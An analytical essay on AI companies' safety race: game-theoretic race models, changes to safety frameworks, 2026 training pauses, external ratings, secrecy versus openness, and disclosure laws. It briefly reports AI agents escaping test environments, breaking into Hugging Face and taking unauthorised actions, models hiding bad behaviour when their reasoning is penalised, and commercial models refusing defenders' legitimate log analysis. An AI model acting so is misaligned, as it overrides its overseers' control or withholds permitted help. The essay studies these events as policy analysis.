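Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the leader took every precaution, it would score 0.5, and the follower could overtake it by cutting its safety to just below 0.6. The follower would do so, since a nearly 60% chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 60%.

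In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. The lead here is 0.4, so if *e* fell to 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 and the risk would drop to 20%. The follower would then have to cut its safety to just below 0.4 to win. It would do equally well by staying behind, because it would get half the value of a success that was 80% likely.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. The lower *µ* is, the more a team can gain by cutting corners. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

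| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, and the top row is the easiest to explain. If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut hurts the team only if it was going to win anyway. With *n* teams, the chance of that is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is 1 for two teams and 0.4 for five. A team in a crowded race has less reason to make its own AI safe because it probably won't win.

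Knowing more about rivals also increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row, because anyone can compare their released models, although the companies can't see one another's unreleased ones.

Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

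The percentages illustrate the incentives and aren't forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, while AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents. In the model, every precaution causes delay, and the teams can't agree to slow down. It also leaves out courts, customers, regulators and employees.

It also assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster. In the earlier example of a $20 billion accident, a company released its product too soon because it expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm. The leader in the race bears the full loss and still accepts a 60% risk, so making companies pay for the damage they cause would not be enough to make a close race safe.

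### What rewards caution?

Liability still helps, because it makes carelessness more expensive whether or not companies are racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability can ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an otherwise critical commentary.

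Some precautions help a company compete, because business customers don't want a model that deletes their files or leaks their data, but others annoy customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had said in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time.

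Competition for staff can also favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. The tactic probably works best for practices that job candidates can see from outside.

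### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is the best test of these opposing pressures. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar policies. This looks like a race to the top, though governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul also encouraged companies to adopt such policies.

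On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions for GovAI, an AI policy think tank:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| If the necessary safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic would pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic could relax its safeguards | Anthropic will adopt some stronger safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
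| Protecting model weights from theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards | Detailed public goals that aren't binding |

Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

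Its main argument was that the risk depends on every frontier company. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In the race model, a team that fears a rival will win takes more risks, but the model doesn't include teams that are careful by nature. If Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, it could reduce the total risk by staying ahead, but every company can believe that it is the more careful one.

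Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting how capable its models were, since crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it decided on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as it was about to cross it, but the episode also supports its claim that the old threshold had created a bad incentive.

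The old pledge was less firm than many people thought. A footnote in its second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

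Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still see a loss, because governments would have noticed if Anthropic had stopped work over a danger. It won't have the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and then justifies a release anyway. The new policy also means that Anthropic needs a reason to raise its safeguards, whereas before it needed a reason to lower them.

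### Exceptions for rivals' behaviour

OpenAI had added an exception of its own a year earlier to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, and warned that standards could fall across companies together.

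Small increases in risk by competing companies can compound. Suppose each company allows itself a release that raises the overall risk by no more than 10% of its current level. After ten such releases by different companies, the risk can reach about 2.6 times its starting level, even though every company has followed the rule.

A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that withholding a dangerous ability may protect nobody once it is freely available elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for a model that could escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds to the chance of an accident.

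### Testing time and models inside companies

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, instead of the months it had once given them. Particle.news's *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* mentions the criticism this caused and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter period doesn't prove that the tests were worse. But testers also need time to follow up on unexpected results.

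Anthropic has described the same pressure in its own work. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. The longer interval gives testers more time, but models can also improve more between tests.

Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that companies run their newest models internally before much safety testing and without the safeguards they use for the public. Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but didn't name any.

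The companies' own statements support part of the warning. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and hadn't covered every internal run in which a model could use tools.

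Testers have to turn some safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and then rely on the test environment to contain it. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely depended on one layer of protection where it needed several. Nothing published shows that haste caused these failures. However, companies can easily save time by cutting internal precautions, since customers can't see them.

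### When companies held back

In 2026 the two leading companies also slowed down several times without an order to do so:

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra |
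| July and August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, for a second time | Another escape from a test environment |
| November | Anthropic | Its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that US export controls forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of voluntary restraint.

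OpenAI's summer pause is the strongest evidence that written policies have some effect. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development when a model reached the "Critical" level. On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it slowed the model's development. It now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. By September 1, when *Path to Astra* (2026) was published, OpenAI had confirmed the rating and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

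Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure environment again in September, despite the improvements the company had made after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's position over the summer was harder to follow. In mid-August it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On September 1 it revealed that it had paused some training after incidents in July (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two statements don't strictly conflict, because it had paused only the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but outsiders learned of the pause only afterwards.

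Caution can also be good for business, because saying a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. The Next Web points out that Anthropic withheld its strongest model and then released a version of it four days before filing to sell shares.

These pauses don't fit the simplest version of the race model, in which nobody slows down alone. But most were short, and three of the five followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time in the summer, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

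The companies' employees probably also helped bring about the pauses. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

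### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of its index. They used 37 indicators in six areas, and could decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. Their evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas:

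| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The companies nearest the frontier generally did best. This fits the model's prediction that a team with a lead can be more cautious, but these companies also have more money and face more scrutiny. Reviewers stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the summer's break-ins and pauses.

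Stelling and colleagues scored only the safety frameworks, rating those of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve without inventing anything.

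The median score for governance, which includes risk culture, audits and decision-making, was 20%, while the companies' best practices combined would have earned 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause.

Both ratings mainly measure documents. The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as safety benchmarks and incidents, but Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. Anthropic had the highest score for its framework in December 2025, and gave up its pledge to pause about two months later. A company with a vague policy could also behave better than its score suggests. Nobody has yet asked large numbers of researchers at AI companies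 which precautions they actually take, as the chemistry surveys did with chemists.

### What investors want

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must describe its business and risks in a registration statement. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

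Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down both the danger and how much the company would give up for safety. By this reading, Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Jacob Coxon had warned about this kind of work on leaving the company.

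An updated filing on November 2 shows how expensive a long pause could be. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, its revenue would take about 13 years to match those commitments. Anthropic is growing fast, so it should take much less time, but only if that growth continues. Existing models would keep earning money during a pause, and the company had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it can afford a six-week pause much more easily than a two-year one.

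Anthropic's shareholders would find it difficult to order Amodei to move faster. The founders hold a special share that lets them largely control the company, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect its public mission. Investors therefore influence the company less through votes than through its need to raise money and pay its bills.

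A company's share price doesn't always fall when it slows down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic announced the six-week delay on November 30, soon after its shares began trading, and that the shares opened about 7% higher. Nolan writes that Anthropic had pushed back the model's training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. The rise is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution, because it reflects one morning's trading and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking may have excited investors that weekend.

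### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pledge to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute's own index had ranked Anthropic first, but with a grade of only C+.

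In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy, arguing that the industry needed to slow down but that stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

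Amodei also conceded the critics' central point that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, even though it has more influence over the others. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and that its example isn't good enough to justify the extra speed. The dispute depends on how many safety practices other companies have copied from Anthropic and how much faster they have moved because of it, but nobody has measured either.

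### Would universities or governments have raced too?

Projects without shareholders have also taken serious risks while competing with rivals. In December 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a disused football field in the middle of the city. They had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but construction there was late and they feared that Germany was ahead. The experiment went safely, but the space race had fatal accidents. In early 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a new spacecraft whose uncrewed test flights had gone wrong.

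These cases show that a race can be dangerous without a profit motive, and the race model doesn't include profit either. But a few famous cases can't show how often public projects take such risks.

Competition is probably the main reason AI companies have weakened their written commitments. The exceptions in those commitments depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic cited competition as its main reason for dropping the pledge. This evidence is flawed because a company would rather blame its competitors than its investors. But the companies' willingness to pause at about the same time as one another suggests that fear of falling behind matters a great deal.

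Companies also face financial and legal pressures that governments don't. A government laboratory doesn't have to sell enough to cover $895 billion of commitments. Governments can sign a treaty to slow down, but rival companies that agreed to do so might break competition law, which may be why Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" way to coordinate. Competition can also lead a laboratory to become a company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 to raise the money it needed for computing power.

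One advantage of companies, also seen in the chemistry laboratories, is that managers can order people to stop. OpenAI halted much of its internal use of frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face break-in.

Handing frontier AI to universities or governments would remove the shareholders, but it wouldn't end the race if several teams still feared losing to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, agreeing on common aims and building trust between rivals. A company could do any of these as well as a state could, if the law allowed it.

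## When is secrecy the safer choice?

Secrecy is safer when publishing a discovery would help people cause harm more than it would help others prevent it. This is mostly the case when no good defence exists and few people could make the discovery themselves. Scientists have sometimes decided that their own work was too dangerous to publish, or even to continue, before any government told them so.

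### The physicists

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom could split when a neutron hit it. If the split released more neutrons, those could split other atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the research from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

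Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They had probably also seen a news release that wrongly said Americans had already announced the main result. In April the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments.

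A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him any doubtful papers, and a small committee of scientists decided which ones to hold back. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, stresses that the arrangement was voluntary.

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon would work. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon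 result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany put far less money and labour into the work than the United States did, so knowing that carbon worked might not have been enough.

The secrecy also did harm. It misled allies as well as enemies, and British and French scientists working in England dismissed carbon too. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941, weren't published until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Their best-known authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, still won a Nobel Prize in 1951, but younger scientists had more to lose. Anderson held back his doctoral thesis, and Szilard suggested paying unknown physicists extra to make up for lost recognition.

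Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb project.

### The biologists

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

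Some laboratories lost months of work because of the pause. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The decision process was not very democratic, because the organisers had chosen who attended and the meeting largely set aside biological weapons and ethics.

The physicists restricted information because they feared an enemy who would read their papers. The biologists mainly feared an accident, which was more likely if other laboratories didn't know about the danger, so they restricted experiments rather than information. AI companies face both problems, and secrecy that keeps a method from criminals could also keep a warning from another developer.

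### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what decides whether a publication makes misuse more or less likely. For attackers, it matters whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread.

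| What researchers publish | What defenders can do about it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users automatically |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Very little |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Almost nothing, since the method doesn't help anyone build a better shelter |

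Software researchers have good reason to publish a flaw once the maker has had time to write a patch, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves and the patch removes it completely for everyone who installs it. By contrast, publishing how to make a biological virus gives attackers information they may lack and gives defenders almost nothing they can use.

Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. Developers can build software to detect fake voices or text, but attackers can train their own models to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction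 of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a full case for secrecy.

Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Who can use it also depends on the form of publication. An expert team may need only the idea in a paper, while a less skilled attacker may need working code. Someone who can't afford to train a model gains most from the weights.

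### Publication and the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined a different danger, which is that openness could make a race closer. If every developer has the same methods, none can pause without falling behind. Suppose making a very powerful AI safe takes six months of extra work after it first runs. A team with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead may be overtaken by a less careful one.

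The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result. In their two-team example, a lead of 0.4 meant a 60% risk of disaster. If publication cut the lead to 0.1, the risk would rise to 90%.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, since outsiders can correct developers who fool themselves about a system's safety. That mistake is easier to make about safety than about abilities, because a system that can't do its job fails quickly and visibly. He therefore favoured sharing safety techniques, as long as that didn't reveal too much else, but was much more wary of sharing code and scientific methods as AI became very advanced.

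Some people who want AI development to slow down argue that publishing almost any research, even on safety, speeds up the race. They have a point. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety work. The method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

But a general ban on publishing would probably do more harm than good. Frontier companies also learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, so a ban would slow them less than it would slow outside safety researchers. Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. A ban would also have stopped OpenAI researchers from warning, in March 2025, that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide bad behaviour. Google has since reported penalising written reasoning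 by accident.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a compromise between secrecy and openness in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

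Critics answered with arguments from the same field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a determined attacker could do the same. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

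Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had relied too much on the comparison with software. Developers may be able to patch a software flaw within a month, but no similar fix protects readers from fake news.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, 264 days after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show who was right. The delay may have been unnecessary, it may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest many criminals.

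OpenAI eventually released the full weights of GPT-2, but it never released those of GPT-3 and sold access to the model instead. In the 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy.

### Should companies release their weights?

The case for openness is partly practical. In November 2024, the browser maker Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 specialists for the Columbia Convening. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), argue that openness lets independent researchers examine a model and lets people in different countries and cultures build safeguards that suit them. Developers who run a model themselves also don't have to worry that its owner will change it without warning.

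The proceedings admit that open models still lack good defences against some attacks, including hidden instructions that hijack a model, and that there are too few safety tests in languages other than English. Some participants worked for companies that release open models, and the organisers had already endorsed openness, so the group was unlikely to conclude that weights should stay private. The proceedings also draw a comparison with software security that Shevlane and Dafoe had questioned.

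Events in July 2026 gave the argument some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. These safeguards delayed the team until it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis.

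*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around the problem that withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A hostile government might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital may have to wait.

In Commey's main example, well-equipped attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute for the withheld weights, and defenders take about 17. After a year, these attackers have a 61% chance of having found one, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the weights at the start would have raised both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But less skilled attackers, who would probably never have found a substitute, would have gained almost 100 points.

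A company can also give chosen defenders a head start, which works only if they finish protecting their systems in time. Suppose defenders take 1/*d* years on average and attackers take 1/*a* years to find a substitute. With a head start of *t* years, the chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers and the public release is:

*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*d* + *a*)*t*</sup>)

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, then *d* is 0.5 and *a* is 4. A one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do hardly any better.

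Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
| Release the weights with safeguards | 44% |
| Give chosen defenders a head start, then release | 31% |
| Keep the weights private and control access | 18% |
| Release the weights with minimal restrictions | 7% |

These shares depend on ranges that Commey chose for the assumptions rather than measured, so they aren't probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in 8% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32%. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a company should find out before it decides, such as how quickly defenders can act. Commey also cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in cybersecurity. If so, keeping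 a model's weights private delays public access to comparable capabilities by months rather than years.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of this reasoning. They say researchers shouldn't excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everybody could use that excuse. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. Both positions make sense if a company considers substitutes that already exist but not ones it only expects. A model that anyone can already download reduces the benefit of withholding a similar one, but a prediction about rivals may come true partly because everyone acts on it.

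### Hiding a method or hiding a danger

Nearly all the arguments for secrecy concern the means to build or use a dangerous ability, such as a training method, a set of weights or a working attack. Few concern evidence that a danger exists, such as a test result or an incident, though debates about openness often confuse the two. A drug company can keep its manufacturing process secret and still publish its trial results and side effects.

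In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses this comparison to support a four-level "disclosure ladder", proposed in July. The ladder would apply to cases that companies already face. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

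Suppose a company asks 40 novices to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Of the 20 who use its model, 12 produce a workable plan, compared with two of the 20 who don't. The company could divide up what it knows like this:

| Level | What Navaie's rule allows | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Results, data and test methods | The scores of 12 and two, the score the company had defined as dangerous, and the safeguards it added |
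| Public with redactions | The same, without the sensitive details | The test procedure, without the questions or the model's answers |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders | The questions, the answers and the model without safeguards, so that biosecurity specialists can repeat the test |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, the material later | A trick that gets around the safeguards, once the company has blocked it |

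Publishing the scores might attract thieves to the model, but it would warn governments and other developers without showing anyone how to make a virus. The questions and answers might have to stay under controlled access indefinitely, because no patch would make them harmless. If the test had found a flaw in a web browser, the company could publish nearly everything once most users had updated.

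Navaie also wants a committee to approve each restriction. It would normally include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would record who might misuse the material, how much harm could follow, whether a partial release would be enough and when to reconsider. A public log would list the members and the kind of material they had withheld, and anyone could appeal.

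Breit's committee did similar work in 1940, but its members had no product to protect. A company could choose friendly reviewers, and Navaie allows the company's own safety staff to replace the outside expert in some cases where the knowledge is proprietary. If the company named its reviewers, critics would at least know whom to question.

### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The physicists gave up credit by keeping quiet, which made their motives easy to believe, but a company often profits from secrecy. As Commey points out, keeping a model's weights private protects the company's subscription income whether or not it keeps anyone safe. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could have served both safety and profit.

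One useful test of a company's claim that something is too dangerous to release is whether it also withholds information that wouldn't help an attacker. Examples include Meta's unpublished study of how people felt after a week without Facebook, how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety researchers, and how many days a company allowed for testing a model. A company may have legitimate business reasons for hiding such things, but it can't say that it is protecting the public. If it publishes them, including the embarrassing ones, its claim becomes more believable. The test also applies to safety research that a company finishes and never publishes.

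Secrecy about training methods is harder to judge, because the methods could help both a business rival and someone building a dangerous model. A company that cites safety as its reason could support that claim by showing the methods in confidence to experts who don't compete with it.

The test also can't identify companies that release too much. Commey notes that a company may publish a model's weights to win users or undercut a competitor, while any misuse harms other people. Openness can therefore be as self-interested as secrecy. A company also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

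## What can oversight use in place of academic openness?

Universities rely largely on scientific credit and tenure to keep research open. Neither has the same effect in a company, so governments, companies and nonprofits have begun to build replacements, including disclosure laws, outside evaluators and whistleblower protections. Most of these are less than two years old, and many still depend on the company's consent.

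### Laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

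New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the duties are law. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each such model, and must normally let independent evaluators test the model.

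| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In use since 2025; the EU has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they would help to reduce the risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
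| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

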